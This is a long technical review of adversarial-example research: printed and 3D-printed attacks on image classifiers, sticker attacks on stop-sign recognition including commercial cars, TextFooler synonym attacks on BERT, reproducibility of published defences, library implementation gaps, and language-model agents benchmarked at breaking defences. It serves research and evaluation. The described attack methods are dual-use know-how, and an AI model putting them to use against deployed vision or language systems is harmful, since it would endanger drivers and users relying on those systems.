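Reported success rates can be misleading for attacks as well as for defences. A successful attack proves that some adversarial examples exist, but its success rate applies only to the conditions of the test. For a printed sign, those conditions include the camera's distance and angle and the system that processes the images. For a sentence, they include a judgement that the altered version still means the same thing. Several well-known attacks had much lower success rates when other researchers changed the conditions or checked that judgement.

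### Photographs of printed images

Early attacks on neural networks assumed that the attacker could give the classifier a digital file. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial examples would still work after being printed and photographed. They used full access to the Inception v3 network to alter ImageNet photographs, printed them beside the clean versions on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a phone. Codes in the corners of each sheet let software straighten and crop the pictures. The researchers held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light and pointed it roughly straight at the page.

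"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared FGSM with two iterative attacks. The "basic" attack repeats small FGSM steps, like PGD without a random start. The other takes small steps towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. The test used only images that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, and counted how many of the altered images it labelled correctly after they were printed and photographed. The table gives the share that stayed misclassified when each pixel value could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

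| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Survived, random images | Survived, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 59.6% | 40.0% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 27.8% | 12.5% |

Each test used 102 images. For the preselected tests, the researchers kept an image only if the network had mislabelled its altered file with at least 80% confidence.

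The attack that worked best on image files worked worst after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks depend on finer patterns, which this process tends to erase. In separate tests with simulated distortions, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the examples from iterative attacks.

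These survival rates overstate the attacks somewhat, because printing causes errors by itself. Kurakin and colleagues wrote that an attacker using FGSM at this budget could expect about two thirds of the images to be mislabelled, but the network also mislabelled about 20% of the photographs of clean images in that test. At a budget of 2, its accuracy on preselected images was 92.2% for photographs of clean images and 93.1% for photographs of least-likely-class examples. The attack had no measurable effect once the images were printed, but the 6.9% of its examples that the network mislabelled still count as survivors.

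*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with a newer phone and reported that printing destroyed the changes made by plain FGSM and PGD, and that the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier survival rate of 87.5% for FGSM, although differences in equipment may explain part of the gap. The researchers then included the real printing and photographing in the attack, using a rough gradient for that step as BPDA does. This reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. Kurakin and colleagues had expected attacks that modelled the camera to do better than theirs.

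### The dispute over distance and angle

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the known attacks would fail on road signs because a car's camera sees each sign from many positions. They used YOLO, a detector that locates and names the objects in a scene, and attacked 100 cropped photographs of stop signs with FGSM, L-BFGS and an iterative attack. They attacked another 30 photographs using a traffic-sign classifier they had trained. They printed all the images on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

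The FGSM budget was set at 51 on a scale of 0 to 255, much larger than usual, to show that even strong changes would fail. The table gives the share of printed signs that YOLO detected.

| Model attacked | Attack | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | None | 65% | 28% |
| YOLO | FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| YOLO | Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |
| Classifier | None | 67% | 30% |
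| Classifier | FGSM | 47% | 7% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% |

The iterative attack on YOLO cut detection by more than half at 0.5 metres and had almost no effect at 1.5 metres, which fits their argument well. But YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, which left little room for any attack to reduce detection further.

FGSM examples made for the classifier were relatively more effective at the longer distance, where detection fell from 30% to 7%. Lu and colleagues attributed this to coarser patterns that stay visible from further away. The sample was tiny, with 30% amounting to nine of 30 signs. Because YOLO judged every photograph, the classifier half of the experiment measured whether examples made for a classifier transfer to a detector, not whether they still fool the classifier.

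The team also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one case YOLO took an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over many frames. Despite the title, they left open whether someone could build an example that worked from most viewpoints.

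Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) answered that question for classifiers in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They agreed that standard attacks fail when the viewpoint changes, so they built viewpoint changes into the attack. They used EOT, the averaging method that later defeated random resizing, to look for one altered image or surface pattern that makes the target label likely on average over many random views. A penalty, weighted by λ, keeps the altered object looking like the original.

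"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first tested its method on 1,000 ImageNet images, each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, Inception v3 gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. The paper then tested surface patterns designed for ten digital 3D models, with 20 target labels for each, and the average success rate over random poses was 83.4%.

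Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, designed to make the network label them "rifle" and "espresso" respectively, and took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints. The network gave the turtle its target label in 82% of the photographs, another wrong label in 16% and a correct one in 2%. For the baseball, the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The network had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

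Athalye and colleagues write that they kept the 3D example with the smallest λ that still gave the target label in over 90% of test views. Anyone who repeats the work should be careful with this instruction, because the largest such λ would give the least visible pattern. The 2013 description of the L-BFGS attack contains the same slip.

The two teams ran different tests. Lu and colleagues tested standard attacks on a detector and varied the distance threefold. Athalye and colleagues attacked a classifier with a method designed for varied views. Their objects could face any direction, but the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. The turtle therefore disproves the idea that changing viewpoints defeat every adversarial example, but it does not contradict the measurements on stop signs. Two printed objects are also weak evidence for Athalye and colleagues' claim to have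 shown "conclusively" that such examples are a practical concern.

Three of the four people who wrote the stop-sign paper soon changed their position on detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the method needed large changes to the objects.

### Stickers on a stop sign

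Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked real road signs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for the change d that minimises

λ‖M·d‖ + N + E[ L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d), t) ]

The mask M limits the change to chosen areas, such as patches that look like graffiti, and N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the average loss for the target label t over many views xᵢ of the sign. Tᵢ moves and turns the stickers to match each view. EOT also averages over views, but this method uses real photographs from different distances and angles as well as simulated changes.

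The team trained two classifiers. LISA-CNN recognised 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN recognised German signs with 95.7% accuracy, but the team had replaced the German stop signs with American ones. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, then filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier returned the chosen speed limit, 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB-CNN.

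| Classifier | Change to the stop sign | Fixed positions | From a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Printed poster covering the sign | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers spelling "love" and "hate" | 66.7% | – |
| GTSRB-CNN | Black and white stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

With only 15 positions, the result at each one changes the success rate by nearly seven percentage points. The team tested angles of 30 degrees or more only from 5 and 10 feet, and took every photograph from beyond 20 feet straight on. Some successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit sign a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

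Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign was framed as in the images used to design the attack. With less careful, partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, and any wrong label for a stop sign is dangerous.

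The stickers therefore work on these two classifiers when the attacker knows their weights and another system has already found the sign. A driving system has to find the sign itself. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues tested the stickers on leading detectors and failed to fool them. Eykholt and colleagues then developed a version of RP2 for detectors and reported success against YOLO.

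### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered signs consistently fooled a car's sign reader in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three other published attacks on four recent cars to find out how far such results generalise. The cars came from a list of five models made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. The team did not reveal which model they left out or which results belonged to which car.

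All three attacks are designed to keep a car from detecting a sign. They are the detector version of RP2 and two attacks that Wang and colleagues call SIB (from 2019) and FTE (from 2022). None had public code, so the team re-implemented them with advice from the original researchers. Under the original test conditions, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, while their SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with the published 60.5%.

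The team built each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on it transferring to the cars' unknown software. Two cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs, including one car that could read both. The team tested all 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign, driving three times for each at 5 miles per hour across a rooftop car park. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

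Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported transfer rates averaging 51.6% between research models. Both successful combinations used the stop sign and the same car, and they worked in all three runs. One used RP2, which had the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and had previously fooled a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars.

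To find out why, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car stores the sign after one brief detection. This requirement is stricter than the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had imagined. Storing signs helps an attack that makes a fake sign appear, because the attack has to succeed only once.

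Suppose the approach has m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let hᵢ and aᵢ be the chances that hiding and appearing attacks succeed in stretch i. The chances of success over the whole approach are:

hiding = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

appearing = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ)

With five stretches, an attack that hides the sign 80% of the time in each succeeds overall only 33% of the time, because it must work in all five. An attack that makes a fake sign appear 20% of the time in each succeeds 67% of the time, because it needs to work in only one. Earlier papers averaged over distances, so they would have reported 80% and 20%.

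Wang and colleagues recalculated the rates for all three hiding attacks on research models, using ordinary road speeds and a range of times needed to store a sign.

| Attack | Full access, average over distances | Full access, with memory | Transfer, average over distances | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
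| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A low success rate in one stretch makes the whole product low. FTE scores lower with full access than in the transfer test because it hid the sign only 3.1% of the time between 15 and 20 metres. The formula also treats the stretches as independent. If a patch that works at one distance usually works at the next, the true rate is higher than the product.

The cars' memory of signs does not explain all the failed attacks on the road. All six attacks failed against the one car that did not store signs in memory, and the only successes were against a car that did. The attacks probably transferred poorly to the cars' software. The slow driving also favoured the cars with memory, because covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour but less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour.

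The team estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one they did not test, so the true share could be lower. On the cars, they tested only attacks that hide signs. By their formula, SIB's method for making fake signs appear succeeds 64.2% of the time when transferred between research models, so fake signs may be the more serious threat.

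### Replacing words with synonyms

Stickers don't change what a stop sign is, so the disputes about attacks on signs were about viewing conditions. Altering a text, however, may change its correct label. Text has no equivalent of an image change too faint to see, because a reader can notice any replaced word.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. It needs only the classifier's output scores. To find the words that matter most, it deletes each in turn and measures the fall in the score F for the correct label Y:

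importance of word w = F_Y(text) − F_Y(text without w)

If a classifier gives a review a score of 0.95 for "positive", and this drops to 0.70 without the word "riveting", the word's importance is 0.25. (The formula adds a further term if the deletion changes the label.) TextFooler then starts with the most important word and works as follows:

1. Collect up to 50 close synonyms, using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning near each other.
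2. Keep only those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each one into the sentence, and discard it if a separate model scores the new sentence as too different in meaning.
4. If any replacement changes the label, use the one that best preserves the meaning score and stop. Otherwise, use the one that lowers the correct label's score most and move to the next word.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. On single sentences from film reviews (a dataset called MR), the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, fell from 86.0% to 11.5% after the attack replaced an average of 16.7% of the words. On longer reviews from the site IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words replaced, and a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.2% to zero. Jin and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of the altered texts, and concluded that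 the attack preserved meaning, grammar and the correct label.

The paper's text describes comparing each new sentence with the original, but its printed algorithm compares it with the latest altered version. If the code follows the algorithm, several small changes could each pass the check but together change the sentence's meaning substantially.

### Human judgements of the altered sentences

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked the output of TextFooler and an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, which searches for substitutions by imitating evolution. They thought people would be too generous if asked whether two sentences were "similar", because sentences that differ by a few words look alike. So they asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required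 an average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People correctly told altered MR sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

One of their examples shows that substitutions can pass the filters and still change a sentence's meaning. BERT correctly labelled this sentence positive: "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride." TextFooler replaced three of the 13 words, changing "riveting" to "baffling", "romantic" to "sappy" and "ride" to "motorbike", and BERT then labelled the sentence negative.

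Each replacement has the same part of speech as the original. "Ride" and "motorbike" are related words, but "ride" here refers to the film. "Sappy" is close to "romantic" but is an insult, and "baffling" turns praise into a complaint. A person reading the new sentence would probably call it negative too. If so, BERT was right and the sentence is not an adversarial example, even though it counts as a successful attack.

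Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its limits on how the text could change. They used human ratings to set the minimum similarity between original and replacement at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences, where 1 is the maximum, and they rejected any change that added a grammatical error. TextFooler's designers report that its minimum for words was 0.7, but Morris and colleagues say it was 0.5. The table compares the attacks on BERT. SNLI and MNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

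| Dataset | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

Success fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points. As with the cars that remember signs, the rate fell because the definition of success changed, while the search for adversarial examples stayed the same. Most of the fall came from the limit on individual words. On MR, removing that limit raised success from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

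Strict automatic thresholds reject some substitutions that a person would accept, so the fall does not mean that nearly all of TextFooler's original examples were invalid. The 10.6% is the share of sentences for which this search found an example that passed the filters, and a better search could find more. Morris and colleagues concluded that language models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, but failed attacks give only an upper bound on robustness.

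Differing definitions of success also distorted the ranking of attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than earlier tests had found for GeneticAttack, but the advantage came from looser rules rather than a better search. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same rules on MR, GeneticAttack did slightly better, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

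Other human evaluations disagree about how bad TextFooler's examples are. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) rates TextFooler the best of the attacks it compares on most criteria, and on one set of Yelp reviews it was the only attack whose paraphrases were not rated poor. This ranking does not show that most of TextFooler's examples are valid. In *AdvExpander* (2020), the majority human answer matched the original label for only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples on a dataset of paired questions. The researchers blamed poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

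People also find it hard to fool a classifier without changing what a text expresses. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers tried to do this by replacing words in film reviews while preserving the sentiment. Other readers found that only 58% of the reviews that fooled the classifier still expressed the intended sentiment. Examples from four automatic attacks, including TextFooler, were about as natural and grammatical as the human-written ones.

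## Whether the original code still runs and whether re-implementations agree

Re-evaluating an old defence requires either working original code or a faithful re-implementation. Old code often no longer runs, and two implementations of the same method can give very different results.

### How many published defences still run

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report the largest count in *AutoAdvExBench*. They wanted to collect as many different defences as they could get running, so that language models could be set to attack them. They started with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to one preprint server over ten years.

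| Stage of selection | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Possibly about adversarial examples | just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about a defence | 1,652 |
| Distinct defences with public code | 211 |
| Reproduced | 46 |

The team filtered the papers first with a simple text classifier and then with the language model GPT-4o. At that stage they preferred including irrelevant papers to missing defences, so some of the 1,652 papers probably do not propose a defence. They then dropped papers that did not link to code and checked the rest by hand. They also removed near-duplicates, keeping only a few of the dozens of papers that propose variants of adversarial training, because these variants differ in how the network learns but make no difference to someone testing it.

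Researchers spent a few hours on each of the 211 remaining papers and reproduced 46, or about 22%. This is the right percentage to quote because dividing 46 by 1,652 would count duplicates and irrelevant papers as failures.

Most of the failures came from outdated libraries, such as version 0.11 of TensorFlow, or from missing instructions for training a model or installing the software it needed. Carlini and colleagues stress that they are not calling the other papers wrong, since in many cases they could not set up a suitable Python environment. More time would probably have fixed some of these failures. Gundersen and colleagues, who allowed more time per study, at least partly reproduced most of the studies that had both code and data.

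Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, had more success with a smaller and more mixed sample of 35 defences against threats including adversarial examples, poisoned training data and model theft. Eleven had no public code, and the team excluded four more because they worked on tabular data instead of images. They got 14 of the remaining 20 working and gave up on the other six because of bugs they could not fix. That is 70% of the defences they tried to run, or 45% if the eleven without code count as failures.

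Sharma and colleagues allowed small repairs, such as replacing outdated packages, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 3% of the published one. According to their notes, MagNet, a 2017 defence that cleans images with an autoencoder, needed little work. TRADES, though newer (2019), would not run in its original form because it depends on an old version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Defensive distillation had no public code, so a new test of it has to begin with a re-implementation, as Carlini and Wagner's did in 2016.

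### An attempt to re-run a certification toolkit

In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) describe trying to re-run VeriGauge, a toolkit that compares methods for proving that a network resists every input change up to a given size. Its code uses a part of TensorFlow that version 2.0 removed. TensorFlow 1 needs Python 3.7 or older, which current operating systems no longer supply, so the team installed an old Python alongside the new one. Another package failed to install because it contained a print command written for Python 2.

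The toolkit then could not use their graphics card, a recent Nvidia model. They switched to an older computer with the same type of card as the original study, but the tests ran out of memory. After they set aside 64 gigabytes of disk space as extra memory, the program tried to allocate 18.5 gigabytes on a graphics card with only 8 gigabytes of memory.

They eventually ran 16 of the original tests, more or less successfully, and published a comparison for one. It gives the accuracy on clean images of five versions of an MNIST network, apparently trained in different ways.

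| Version of the network | Original | Re-run | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.05% | 95.00% | 0.05 |
| Adv1 | 98.00% | 98.00% | 0.00 |
| Cadv1 | 96.89% | 96.00% | 0.89 |
| Adv3 | 83.27% | 78.00% | 5.27 |
| Cadv3 | 35.87% | 28.00% | 7.87 |

Moulton and colleagues take the last two differences as evidence that the original study reproduces poorly. There may be a simpler explanation. Every re-run figure is a whole percentage, as it would be in a test on 100 images, while the original figures look like results from the full test set of 10,000. For an accuracy of 83% measured on 100 images, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is

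√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.038

or about 4 percentage points. For an accuracy of 36% it is about 5 points. If the re-run did use 100 images, both differences are less than twice the standard error, and the networks could be exactly the same. Nor do the differences suggest weakness under stronger attacks, as Moulton and colleagues also propose, because the figures are for clean images.

They recommend containers, which package a program with the exact versions of the software it needs. Sharma and colleagues did this for the defences they added to their own testing system. A container would have prevented most of the trouble Moulton and colleagues had with Python and TensorFlow, but not their shortage of memory.

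### How AttackBench scores an attack

Many researchers take attacks from a public library instead of writing their own, so a weak implementation in one library can affect many papers. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original researchers' code.

Their measure, called optimality, uses the curve of a network's accuracy as the perturbation budget grows. A stronger attack lowers the curve sooner and leaves less area beneath it. The benchmark also builds an imaginary best attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this best attack reduces accuracy to zero. An attack's score is then

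optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

where A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀ and A* is the area for the best attack. B is the network's clean accuracy multiplied by ε₀, which is the area left by an attack that never succeeds.

Suppose a network labels four images correctly, and two attacks find these smallest changes:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
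| First attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second attack | 3 | 1 | 2 | none found |
| Best of both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Here ε₀ is 4 and the clean accuracy is 1, so B is 4. The area under each curve is the average of the distances, counting any failure as 4. That gives 2.5 for each attack and 2 for the best of both, so each attack scores (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2), or 75%. The first attack fooled the network on every image and the second failed on one, but the second found smaller changes for two of the others.

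The score is relative to the attacks in the comparison, so adding a stronger one can lower the other attacks' scores. A re-implementation that follows the printed formula may also be wrong, because the formula appears to calculate B from the accuracy at ε₀. That accuracy is zero for the best attack, and the accompanying text makes clear that the formula should use the clean accuracy instead.

### The same attack in different libraries

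Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, and averaged each attack's scores across the networks for each dataset. They allowed every attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. They report 815 experiments in total, but the numbers they list for the two datasets add up to 650.

The most striking gap on CIFAR-10 is for Auto-PGD, the attack with an adjustable step size that also forms part of AutoAttack. Its L1 version had an optimality score of 90.9% with the original code and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Their success rates were much closer. With no limit on the size of the change, the original fooled the networks on 100% of images and the ART version on 98.8%.

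The gap arose because ART's version of Auto-PGD starts from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. Auto-PGD works at one fixed budget, so Cinà and colleagues ran it at a series of budgets to find the smallest that worked. ART's version made five starts at each budget and used up the 2,000 passes before it could try the smaller ones. In an ordinary test, with one budget and no cap on computation, extra restarts help the attacker, as they did against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The gap therefore doesn't mean that earlier tests with ART's version were wrong.

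A more worrying gap appears on ImageNet, where Auto-PGD scored 97% under the L-infinity norm in a library called AdvLib and 39.1% with the original code. Under L2, the scores were 95.9% and 36.2%. AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy, which fails when a network's logits are very large. The choice of loss can also make a defence look too strong in an ordinary test. The L2 figures are less certain, because a summary table in *AttackBench* groups the two versions as performing alike.

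Some implementations of the C&W attack and of FAB, another part of AutoAttack, are merely inefficient. They calculate the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes instead of one, so the attack completes fewer steps within the limit. C&W's usual settings also call for 10,000 steps in each of several searches, which Cinà and colleagues had to shorten to fit the limit.

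They also found programming errors that made attacks crash:

- The original code for an attack called BB stops if its starting points do not fool the network on every image.
- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library fails on a batch if one image has a label number equal to the number of classes.
- The L0 version of an attack called FMN in the Foolbox library can look for a position outside its own data while bringing a perturbation back within the budget.

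An unsuitable loss or a badly chosen number of restarts is harder to notice than a crash, because the attack still finishes and returns a plausible number.

Implementations from AdvLib, Foolbox and the original researchers often ranked near the top, while those from ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust did so less consistently. No attack reached 100% optimality, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found. This supports using several attacks together, as AutoAttack does.

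### The DEEPSEC dispute

In 2019 Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC, a platform with 16 attacks and 13 defences, at a leading security conference. They intended it for uniform comparisons of methods that earlier papers had tested differently. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini argued that the platform's results were wrong even for FGSM, the simplest attack.

DEEPSEC reported that FGSM, with ε = 0.3, made an undefended MNIST network misclassify 30.4% of images. When Carlini ran the released code according to its instructions, he got 38.3%. He then copied the network's weights into TensorFlow and attacked it with FGSM from CleverHans, an older library. The network misclassified 61% of images, twice the published figure.

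Copying a network between software frameworks can introduce mistakes, so Carlini made two checks. He confirmed that the original and the copy gave the same label with the same confidence on every training and test image. He also saved the adversarial examples and ran them through the original DEEPSEC network, which again misclassified 61%. Because DEEPSEC had tested this same network, the second check shows that DEEPSEC's FGSM had missed a large share of the adversarial examples that a correct version finds.

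Re-running the released code did not reproduce the published number, and the re-implementation showed that neither that number nor the re-run's was a good measure of FGSM. Carlini could not explain either discrepancy. Even 61% is lower than the 88% to 89% found in earlier FGSM tests on other undefended MNIST networks, but those networks had different weights and designs.

Carlini also found that DEEPSEC's version of PGD training differed from Mądry and colleagues' method in three ways. It mixed clean images into the training loss, used a much smaller network than they had recommended, and trained on MNIST for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Carlini suggested that these changes might explain why DEEPSEC ranked a more basic form of adversarial training above PGD training, but he did not retrain the defence to check.

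His objections to the design of the comparison would apply even if the code had no errors. DEEPSEC generated its adversarial examples on an undefended network and then tested each defended network on them. This measures only whether the examples transfer and leaves out attacks that target the defence itself. Uesato and colleagues had found the same fault in the test of the guided denoiser.

DEEPSEC also judged defences by their average accuracy over many attacks. Suppose one defence keeps 90% accuracy against two attacks and 0% against a third, while another keeps 55% against all three. The first defence has the higher average, 60%, but an attacker would choose the third attack and defeat that defence completely.

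DEEPSEC's comparison of attacks had a related flaw. An attack that takes a single step towards the least likely class succeeded on only 134 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and DEEPSEC tested the defences on those 134 alone. The PGD-trained network labelled 61.2% of them correctly, compared with 83.7% of the examples from the iterative version of the attack, which had succeeded on all 1,000 images. The single-step attack looks stronger only because the calculation leaves out its 866 failures. If the PGD-trained network had labelled all of those correctly, its accuracy against the single-step attack would have been about 95%.

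The copy of the critique on Carlini's website is an unfinished draft, with placeholders for the references, parts of the argument and the margin of error for the 38.3%. The FGSM result is still credible because of the check with saved images. The criticism of the training loss is harder to assess because this copy lacks the formulas.

A re-run exposed one of DEEPSEC's errors, but re-running code can also repeat a mistake. The error in Sabre, the 2024 defence that Carlini broke by correcting one line, was in its evaluation code, so anyone who ran that code unchanged would have repeated the faulty test. Public code allowed someone to find the problem in both cases, as it did with the pruning erratum.

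### Language models as testers

Carlini and colleagues had collected their 46 papers to see whether language models could take over this kind of testing. They got 51 implementations from these papers, because some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one version. They added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, whose designers had rewritten published defences to be short and easy to analyse.

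The tester is a language model agent that can write code, run it and revise it based on the results. It has to alter 1,000 images within an L-infinity limit of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these success rates:

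| Agent | Teaching exercises | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best group of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Success on these simplified versions is therefore a poor predictor of performance on research code. The scores date from July 2025, and newer models have since replaced both.

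An earlier version of the study, from March 2025, shows at which steps the attacks failed. The agent had to complete four steps in order. The table gives the number of real defences on which Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best model on real defences at the time, completed each step.

| Step | Completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence in a standard form | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
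| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

Twenty of the 40 failures came at the first step, before any attack. Many defences alter the image with complicated Python code that the agent could not convert into the standard form. For some randomised defences, the agent had a correct version but rejected it because the outputs did not match exactly. When the agent reached PGD but the defence masked its gradients, the agent never overcame the masking.

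Old software was an obstacle for the agents too. None of the models in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1. They kept calling functions that do not exist in that release, and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. Giving an agent the paper describing the defence or a published attack on it did not help.

The benchmark leaves out the hardest cases because it contains only defences that people had already managed to run. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because the collection includes some adversarially trained networks, and the best such networks on RobustBench keep well over half their clean accuracy under the strongest known attacks. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a success in the benchmark does not prove that a defence is broken, since they may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences. An agent's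 result therefore still needs a comparison between the copy and the original, the same check that exposed the pruning error.

The agents were cheap to run, however. In the March version, attacking each defence cost $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model, and one agent needed 24 to 56 hours on a single graphics card for all 75 defences.

### Upkeep of the attack libraries

Attack libraries also depend on software that keeps changing. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 public tools for testing robustness. They called a tool active if someone had changed its main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of the other had archived it, which makes it read-only.

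| Tool | First change | Latest change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 2016 | 2023 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 2024 | Inactive |
| ART | 2017 | 2025 | Active |
| DEEPSEC | 2019 | 2019 | Inactive |
| TorchAttacks | 2019 | 2023 | Inactive |
| DeepRobust | 2019 | 2025 | Inactive |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 2023 | Inactive |

Only ART is still active among these tools. The other four active tools in the study are more specialised or more recent. CleverHans, which Carlini used to check DEEPSEC, has more GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) than any other tool in the study, but nobody has changed its main code since 2023. One person made all five recorded changes to DEEPSEC in 2019, so anyone who downloads it now gets the 2019 code.

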